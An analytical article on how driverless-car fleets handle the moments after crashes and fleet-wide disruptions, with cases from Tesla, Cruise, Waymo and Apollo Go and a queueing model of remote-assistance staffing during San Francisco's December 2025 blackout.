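Outsiders learned of the first two crashes only in May 2026, when the narratives of Tesla's 17 robotaxi crashes to that point became public. Nothing else in the file would have alerted them. In the copy of the January report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), the driver-type field reads "None", although the narrative describes a teleoperator taking control. The Houston crash was the first for which Tesla used the remote category.

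The crash speeds have fallen from 8 and 9 mph to 2 mph or less. Tesla may have told its remote drivers to go more slowly, or it may be chance that the later crashes all happened in confined spaces. The company is not known to have announced any change. All five crashes happened below its 10 mph limit, so the limit would not have prevented any of them.

### What happens just after a crash

The most harmful case so far occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified it as a side impact. The software responded to side impacts by pulling over and clearing the lane, and the car reached 7.7 mph while dragging her.

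The remote centre could not have prevented the dragging. The car began to move again within seconds, and the first clip to reach the centre was three seconds long and showed only the impact. The outcome in the first moments after a crash depends on the software's default response.

Cruise left the dragging out of its first crash report to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million over its incomplete reports.

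An onboard supervisor probably could not have avoided the first impact, because the woman landed in front of the car with almost no warning. But a supervisor would almost certainly have prevented the dragging. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after such a crash. Cruise never resumed driverless rides, so the change was never tested in service.

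On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl outside her school in Santa Monica. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road behind the SUV ahead, which hid her until she emerged.

An empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked, struck a student pedestrian, and stopped in its lane almost at once, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

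A remote worker in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. The car therefore moved only after a person had been able to look at the scene, whereas Cruise's software did not wait for that. But Santa Monica was an easier case, because the girl had walked away and nobody was under the car. A remote worker relying on the car's cameras may have trouble seeing beneath it. NHTSA is also examining Waymo's response after the impact, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), and neither agency has published its conclusions.

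Waymo says its car slowed to under 6 mph before hitting the girl, and that in its model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, a safety driver could not have prevented the collision by braking sooner than the software did.

A supervisor might still have been driving more slowly. The street had double-parked cars, children and a crossing guard, and the crash happened about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Under steady braking, stopping distance is proportional to the square of speed, so a car travelling at just under 16 mph (√(17² − 6²)) could have stopped in the distance the Waymo took to slow from 17 to 6 mph. At 15 mph, only 2 mph slower, the Waymo would probably have stopped just short of her with the same reaction and braking. The limit at that spot was 25 mph, so the Waymo was not speeding, but NHTSA is asking whether it was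 cautious enough for a school at drop-off time.

### Many cars need help at once

A remote centre with enough staff for an ordinary day can still fail when something affects the whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to much of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came so close together that the workers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

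Waymo suspended the service. HeadTopics reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that stalled cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. These figures need confirmation, because the same article misdescribes the question the remote worker answered in the Austin school-bus case.

If 1,000 cars requested help at the same moment and each request took 30 seconds to answer, the backlog would take 30,000 seconds of work to clear. Waymo had 70 workers on duty in February 2026. Even if they were doing nothing else, that many workers would need 30,000 / 70 = 429 seconds, or just over seven minutes. The average car would wait in a traffic lane for about three and a half minutes.

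During a blackout, however, a car that gets its answer soon reaches another dark signal and may ask again. Let *N* be the number of cars affected, *c* the number of workers, *s* the time each answer takes and *Z* the driving time between one answer and the next request. When the workers are all busy, they complete *c*/*s* requests a minute, and the average wait for a free worker settles at:

wait = *N* × *s* / *c* − (*Z* + *s*)

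If the result is zero or less, the workers can keep up, apart from short queues when requests happen to bunch. The table assumes 70 workers and answers that take half a minute:

| Cars affected | Driving time between requests | Average wait | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 minutes | Little or none | Few |
| 500 | 2 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 150 |
| 1,000 | 2 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 650 |
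| 1,000 | 20 minutes | Little or none | Few |

If 1,000 cars each requested help every two minutes, nearly two-thirds of them would be stopped, waiting for a worker. These inputs are illustrative, since Waymo has not published how many cars the blackout affected or how often they requested help. The real effect could be worse, because a stopped car blocks the ones behind it and the same workers serve Waymo's other cities.

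The last row shows why hiring more people is an expensive remedy. Waymo would need about 200 workers on duty, nearly three times its existing 70, to keep up with 1,000 cars that each requested help every two minutes. The existing 70 could keep up if the cars requested help a tenth as often. Waymo chose to reduce the requests, and said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it would revise its emergency plans.

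Waymo had its cars ask for confirmation as a precaution. After this fix they ask less often, so they will more often act on their own mistakes. Waymo has not published evidence of how well the updated cars cope with a large power cut. California's SB 1246 will require communications capacity, but a company could have enough of it and still have too few people to answer the cars' requests.

Safety drivers would have solved most of the problem in San Francisco. Human drivers are used to treating dark signals as stop signs, and each safety driver would have had only one car to handle. They would still have been stuck in the traffic jams that the blackout caused for everyone, but they could have moved aside for an emergency vehicle.

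More than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Local police suspected a systems fault, but Baidu has still not said what made the cars stop.

What is known about staffing doesn't fit well with the explanation that there were too few remote workers. Press accounts from 2024 put Apollo Go at about one worker for every three cars in Wuhan. At that ratio, 100 stopped cars would have had about 33 workers. If each car took five minutes to drive remotely to the kerb, they could have cleared the road in about 15 minutes. At Pony.ai's claimed ratio of one worker for every 20 cars, it would have taken an hour and 40 minutes. Baidu may have moved towards that ratio since 2024, in which case staffing could have been part of the problem.

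A fault in the network or in Baidu's central computers would be more serious. It could stop the cars and also cut them off from the remote workers meant to rescue them, so adding more workers would not help. In San Francisco the cars could still reach the remote centre, but they had to wait in a long queue. If the connection is lost, either the car must be able to leave the traffic lane without advice, or an employee must be close enough to reach it quickly.

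Onboard supervisors would very probably have helped in Wuhan, as long as the steering and pedals still worked. They could have driven the cars to the kerb within minutes or, failing that, led the passengers to safety. When Apollo Go's cars returned to the city in July, some had safety drivers, though Baidu has not said whether the stoppage was the reason.

No second stoppage on the same scale is widely known. That is weak evidence that Apollo Go fixed the problem, because it returned to only part of Wuhan and nobody outside the company and the government knows what the problem was.
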